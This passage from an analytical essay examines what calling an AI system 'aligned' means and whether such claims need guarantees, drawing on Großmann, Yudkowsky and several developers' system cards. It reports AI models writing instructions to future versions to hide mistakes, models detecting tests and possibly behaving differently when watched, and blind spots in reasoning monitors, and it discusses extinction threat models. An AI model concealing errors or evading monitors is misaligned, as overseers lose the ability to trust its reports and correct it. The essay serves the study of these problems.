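Kirk and colleagues ask people to state their choice among the four approaches, which they call "knowing and reporting your coordinates", but they don't say that any one is best. A developer who wants to enforce one policy needs prescriptive definitions, while a researcher studying how opinions differ needs descriptive ones. Kirk and colleagues also want developers to say who did the rating, since a few American crowdworkers can end up setting the standard for users everywhere.

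They therefore propose specification, which doesn't involve a proof or a failure rate. Two developers could report the same coordinates even if one's model lied ten times as often as the other's. Specification also doesn't always settle the meaning. In one project they describe, agreement among raters was low even though they had precise definitions of safety and three other traits.

There is good evidence that researchers often leave the word undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. But a word can have several meanings without being meaningless. The three concepts that Jha and colleagues describe differ, but each specifies what is aligned and what it is aligned to.

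Kirk and colleagues also accept that people disagree mostly at the margins. Raters probably assume that a model shouldn't endanger life, even if nobody tells them so. So "aligned" is vague in ordinary use, but it becomes meaningless only when a speaker can't or won't say which meaning she intends.

### Großmann's case against alignment

Großmann argues that alignment is underspecified and that a better definition wouldn't be enough, because nobody can guarantee alignment in general even once it is specified, and aligned systems together wouldn't make society safe.

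He separates specification into three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what humans actually want and what an action will lead to, and coping with a target that changes. Even a narrow aim like removing bias requires a decision about the target. Some researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a language system but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which was a stereotype and which was part of the meaning.

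His example of the second problem is an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work seems harmless until a new disease emerges that relies on a similar interaction and makes the same knowledge dangerous. The third problem is worse if AI systems cause the change. People who talk to them every day may come to accept machines making more decisions, and later systems would then face a more lenient standard.

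His case against general guarantees draws mostly on the theorems and training failures covered in earlier sections. He adds that useful and harmful abilities can overlap. Suppose a model is allowed to build secure software but not to help anyone attack it. It finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and avoids the faulty function with an odd workaround. The model has done nothing wrong, but an attacker who sees the workaround may learn where to look.

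Großmann argues that alignment doesn't generally carry over from the parts of a society to the whole. In one study he cites, researchers built groups of agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The groups achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He grants that no such study has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so working in groups may have exposed faults that were already there.

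Feedback can also cause harm without any such fault. If a program sends police to areas with recorded crime, they will record more crime there because more officers are looking, and the program will then send even more police.

Großmann concedes a good deal to his opponents:

- People can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.
- Aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process is more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, though someone then has to say what makes a process fair.
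- Conflicting objectives don't prevent anyone from building useful systems.
- Many applications don't need perfect behaviour.

These concessions make his position much milder than his paper's title. His remaining claims are that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, and that good models alone don't make a safe society. Both are plausible, but neither applies to a dam operator who wants a guarantee only about how the gates behave under a limited set of conditions.

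### Misalignment in hindsight

Großmann's paper is more useful on how people diagnose failures. An intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result that the user would have endorsed. If nobody settles beforehand which of these counts, almost any harm can later be called "unintended", and therefore misalignment. Misalignment then explains every failure, and no evidence could count against that explanation.

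Großmann says that counting every bad outcome as misalignment makes misalignment hard to falsify. That is true, but this rule also makes a claim of alignment easy to falsify, because a single unlucky accident refutes it. Similarly, if doctors blamed the drug for every death in a trial, nobody could dispute the diagnosis, and no drug tested on enough elderly patients would count as safe.

Doctors account for luck by comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Outcomes can be evidence of misalignment in the same way. One unwanted hotel sale might be a misunderstanding, but if competent managers make such a sale once in 100,000 cases and a system makes three in 200, bad luck is not a believable explanation. Großmann is right that a harmful outcome can't establish misalignment by itself, but this doesn't count against definitions based on results. Brown and colleagues' definition,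 for example, fixes the human's reward function first and then averages over chance outcomes.

His remedy is to judge a system against a target that people fixed in advance. He compares this with the law of negligence, where liability depends on what someone could have known at the time, and not just on whether things turned out badly. In his example, an AI system in the year 2000 invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If Transformers later did society severe harm, a standard based on eventual consequences would count the system as misaligned all along, even though it had done just what its users wanted. Such a standard also has no cutoff date, so the verdict could change in 2030 and again in 2050.

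Judging a system by what it could have known in advance doesn't excuse every mistake. The hotel's owner never told the system to keep the building, but a careful manager would have known before the sale that she might object.

Fixing the target seems to conflict with Großmann's own point that values change. The simplest answer is to date the target, as engineers do when they say that a building meets the 2010 fire code. That statement stays true when the code improves, though the building may need another inspection. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI revised its public description of how it wants its models to behave and organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. A claim that a model follows the October 2026 version has a definite date but less definite content, since "harm minimisation"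 leaves a lot to interpretation.

A fixed target will also leave out harms that nobody foresaw, as the dam's specification did not account for the people fishing from the bank. After such a harm, it is better to say that the controller met a bad target than that it was never really aligned, so that the engineers know to change the target rather than the controller.

### Whether a guarantee is part of the meaning

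The best argument for the meaning claim starts from why people use the word "aligned". A customer who hears that a model is aligned takes this as a reason to rely on it. If a model could count as aligned however it behaved, calling it aligned would give her no reason to rely on it.

That is right, but a word can imply something about behaviour without guaranteeing it. When someone calls her accountant honest, she isn't stating a failure rate, and nobody has certified him, but she would still be wrong if half his invoices turned out to be fake.

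A guarantee isn't part of the meaning of "aligned". A cautious researcher would say about many models, "this model may be aligned, although nobody has shown it". That sentence makes sense, but it would be a contradiction if "aligned" meant guaranteed to be aligned. "Certified" is different, as is "rated" for a bridge, because an aircraft can't be certified until an authority certifies it.

Reserving the word "aligned" for systems that come with a guarantee would end some loose use of it in advertising. But if "aligned" meant "guaranteed to behave in accordance with human values", people would need another word for behaving that way, with or without a guarantee, and every dispute about alignment would move to that word.

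The meaning claim is therefore false. Its defenders can still make the weaker point that calling a system aligned should rule out some behaviour. Even under Christiano's definition, a system that knowingly buys the wrong fruit is not aligned.

### Whether anyone can know without a guarantee

People often know that a friend is honest without calculating anything. They have seen her in many situations, they understand roughly how she thinks, and most people find it hard to keep up a deception for years. The best argument for the knowledge claim is that this kind of support is weak or missing for AI systems. A model's internal workings may not resemble a person's, each new version has a short track record, and it may behave differently when it detects a test.

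*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* describes weaknesses in one of Anthropic's own assessments. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning that it doesn't write down. The assessment underestimated how often the model detected that it was being tested. The evaluators were largely models from the same family, so they may have agreed only because they made the same mistakes. The review concludes that some verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, though it doesn't claim that the model was unsafe.

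Mowshowitz asks in *Claude Opus 4.6* whether passing every test for some property would mean that a model had that property. If not, people need better tests, because passing the current ones can't show whether the model has it.

Medicine also supports the knowledge claim. For centuries, doctors bled their patients and were sure it helped, because they remembered the ones who recovered anyway. Controlled trials replaced this confidence with measurement, and the result of a good trial is close to a statistical guarantee.

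But knowledge can't always require a guarantee, because every guarantee depends on assumptions, and it only gives people knowledge if they know those assumptions are true. An engineer who certifies a bridge has to know that the river hasn't undermined its piers, and she knows this because a diver went down and looked. If she needed a guarantee to know that, she would need another to know that the diver's torch was working, and so on without end.

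The claim is more plausible for very rare failures. A hotel owner who checks 300 randomly chosen letters from her assistant and finds nothing wrong can be fairly sure that fewer than one in 100 are bad. Writing down her method and assumptions would give her a guarantee, but it would add little to what she knows.

Nobody can learn from failure-free use alone that a system causes a disaster less than once in a billion uses, because the zero-failure bound would require far too many uses. Aviation regulators can't fly a new design for billions of hours before they approve it either. They combine tests of the parts with an analysis of how the parts could fail together, and their conclusion depends on the quality of that analysis. For failures this rare, the knowledge claim is close to the truth, because people can't observe enough uses to rely on experience and need an argument with explicit assumptions.

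### Whether anyone may deploy without a guarantee

The usual argument for the deployment claim is that rare failures add up as use grows. Großmann concludes that people can't treat the alignment problem as solved in practice just because individual failures are rare.

Repetition alone doesn't support this conclusion, because the benefits add up too. If the hotel's assistant saves more in wages than it costs in refunds over 1,000 letters, it will also do so over a million. Regulators think about drugs in a similar way. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 could be a good treatment for leukaemia and a terrible one for hay fever, and treating more patients doesn't change either judgement.

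Scale matters much more when one failure would be irreversible and affect everyone, because no number of routine successes, such as good letters, would make up for it. If each use carries a one-in-a-billion chance of such a disaster, a billion uses carry a 63% chance of at least one.

It also matters when failures spread. Großmann mentions systems that copy themselves, so that one failure affects many others. Suppose each failure causes r more on average. As long as r is below 1, one original failure leads to an expected total of

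1 / (1 − r)

If each failure causes r more on average, one original failure leads to an expected total of 2 failures when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the expected total is infinite, and halving the number of original failures doesn't make it finite. People then need a limit on how failures spread rather than a low failure rate.

Großmann's last reason is that competition may favour systems that persist and perform well, even if they become less aligned in the process. In that case, a failure rate measured in January may underestimate the rate in December.

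In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, to kill everyone if people build it on anything like the present path. Even so, he says he isn't asking for "provable" alignment, exact agreement with human values or absolute certainty. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

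Yudkowsky's standard is far lower than any regulator would accept for a household appliance. He sets it that low to argue that nobody is on course to meet even that. He thinks most of the work is in getting from near-certain extinction to some chance of survival, and that bringing the risk below 5% would then take only slightly more effort.

He still wants "justifiable cause to believe" that the system won't kill everyone. That would be an extremely lax guarantee if it came with a scope and some assumptions. So he rejects the demand for proof but doesn't accept that people can deploy such a system on trust.

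Großmann criticises a 2026 MIRI statement that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. He takes it to mean that people could solve the problem once and for all. Yudkowsky's essay suggests a more modest reading, in which the problem counts as solved when people can survive their first really dangerous system.

Even a low standard can be hard to test. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 50% takes only five trials without a failure, but each trial would have to use a system that could kill everyone if it failed, and people might not survive the first. Yudkowsky calls the first such trial the "first critical try". Weaker systems can be tested safely, but he expects some problems to appear only at higher levels of ability. A statistical guarantee from ordinary testing therefore wouldn't settle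 the matter for him, because it wouldn't cover the dangerous cases.

The best reply to the deployment claim is that waiting can also cause harm. If nobody can provide a guarantee, demanding one amounts to a ban, and patients may die for lack of a drug that an AI system would have found. The demand might also push developers to certify whatever is easiest to certify.

That reply succeeds for uses where people can see the failures, limit them and pay for the damage, so the deployment claim is false as a general rule. The reply is much weaker where a single failure would do irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk and can't check the developer's evidence. They can reasonably demand a guarantee against that particular harm, and refuse the system if nobody can give one.

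Aviation combines a guarantee with the continuous monitoring that Großmann prefers to one-time certification. Airlines inspect certified aircraft throughout their working lives, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type after a crash. That would be a sensible model for most AI systems. It wouldn't help with the system Yudkowsky has in mind, because that system's first failure would kill everyone who could respond to it.

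### Testing whether a claim has content

A claim of alignment can have content without being a guarantee. Someone who hears one can ask for four things:

- A target: what is the system supposed to do or avoid?
- A scope: in which situations, and for how long?
- A tolerable failure rate: how often may it fail before the claim is false?
- A refuting observation: what could someone see that would show the claim to be wrong?

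These cover three of the five components of a guarantee and leave out the assumptions and the evidence, so the test shows only whether a claim is specific enough to dispute, and a false claim can pass. For example, "This model never lies to anyone" passes because it specifies a target (lying), a scope (every conversation) and a tolerable rate (zero). A single lie would refute it, and it is almost certainly false.

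The table applies it to three published statements.

| Statement | Target | Scope | Tolerable rate | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: present techniques won't produce an AGI that leaves survivors | Not killing everyone | Powerful AGI, built with present techniques | He predicts failure with a probability of about 1 | Such an AGI operates, and people survive |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 is "broadly well-aligned" | "Undesirable behavior" | Anthropic's tests | "Low" | None stated |
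| OpenAI: a form of concealment appeared in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's | Instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour | Monitored summaries from two training runs | None stated | A recount gives different figures |

The test works just as well on claims that alignment is missing, such as Yudkowsky's. His claim passes because survivors would be strong evidence against it. If an AGI turned out to be harmless, he could say that it hadn't been powerful enough to count, but he limits this defense by giving examples of dangerous ability, such as being able to build microscopic machines and having permission to do so. People who think he is wrong can therefore say what they expect to happen instead, although building such an AGI to find out would be risky.

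In its system card, Anthropic says that testing found Opus 4.5 to be "a broadly well-aligned model, with low rates of undesirable behavior". This claim fails the test because "low" has no number attached, so a reader who caught the model lying couldn't say whether Anthropic had been wrong. But the sentence summarises a long assessment that covers flattery, sabotage and other named behaviour, so the target is less vague than it sounds. Anthropic could make the claim testable by choosing one of these behaviours and adding a number, for example that the model knowingly hides a mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 coding sessions.

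Comparisons between models are more definite, but people can easily mistake better alignment for lower risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of another of Anthropic's system cards, quotes the company as calling Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", while also saying that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Both can be true. If a new model misbehaves a fifth as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage doubles.

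Comparisons can also hide a gradual change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the company had already assessed another model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. That is a reasonable way to assess one model. But if each of ten successive models were 10% riskier than the last, too little for anyone to call it a new concern, the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high. A fixed limit would prevent this. Mowshowitz raises a similar issue in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's threshold for biological risk. The results keep rising and the company keeps judging that they aren't yet high enough, so he asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

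Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that, during training, OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future iterations for hiding mistakes. The company found such instructions in 2.15% of the working summaries it monitored for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are a precise claim about one kind of behaviour, and anyone with access to the summaries could check them. The detected rate was about eight times lower for Astra, which suggests an improvement unless Astra was better at hiding such instructions from the monitor.

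As a claim of alignment, it lacks only a statement of what rate would be tolerable. Readers can see that 0.27% is better than 2.15%, but can't tell whether OpenAI considers it good enough. In a broader statement quoted by Engadget, OpenAI says the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, but it doesn't specify there what degree would be sufficient.

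Publishing a forecast of misaligned behaviour before release would help, because the developer, and outsiders with access to the records, could compare it with what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting such behaviour by simulating the model's use on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI could pass the test without a theorem by saying that it expects the next model to conceal mistakes in fewer than 0.2% of the summaries, and that it will pause training if the figure goes above 0.5%.
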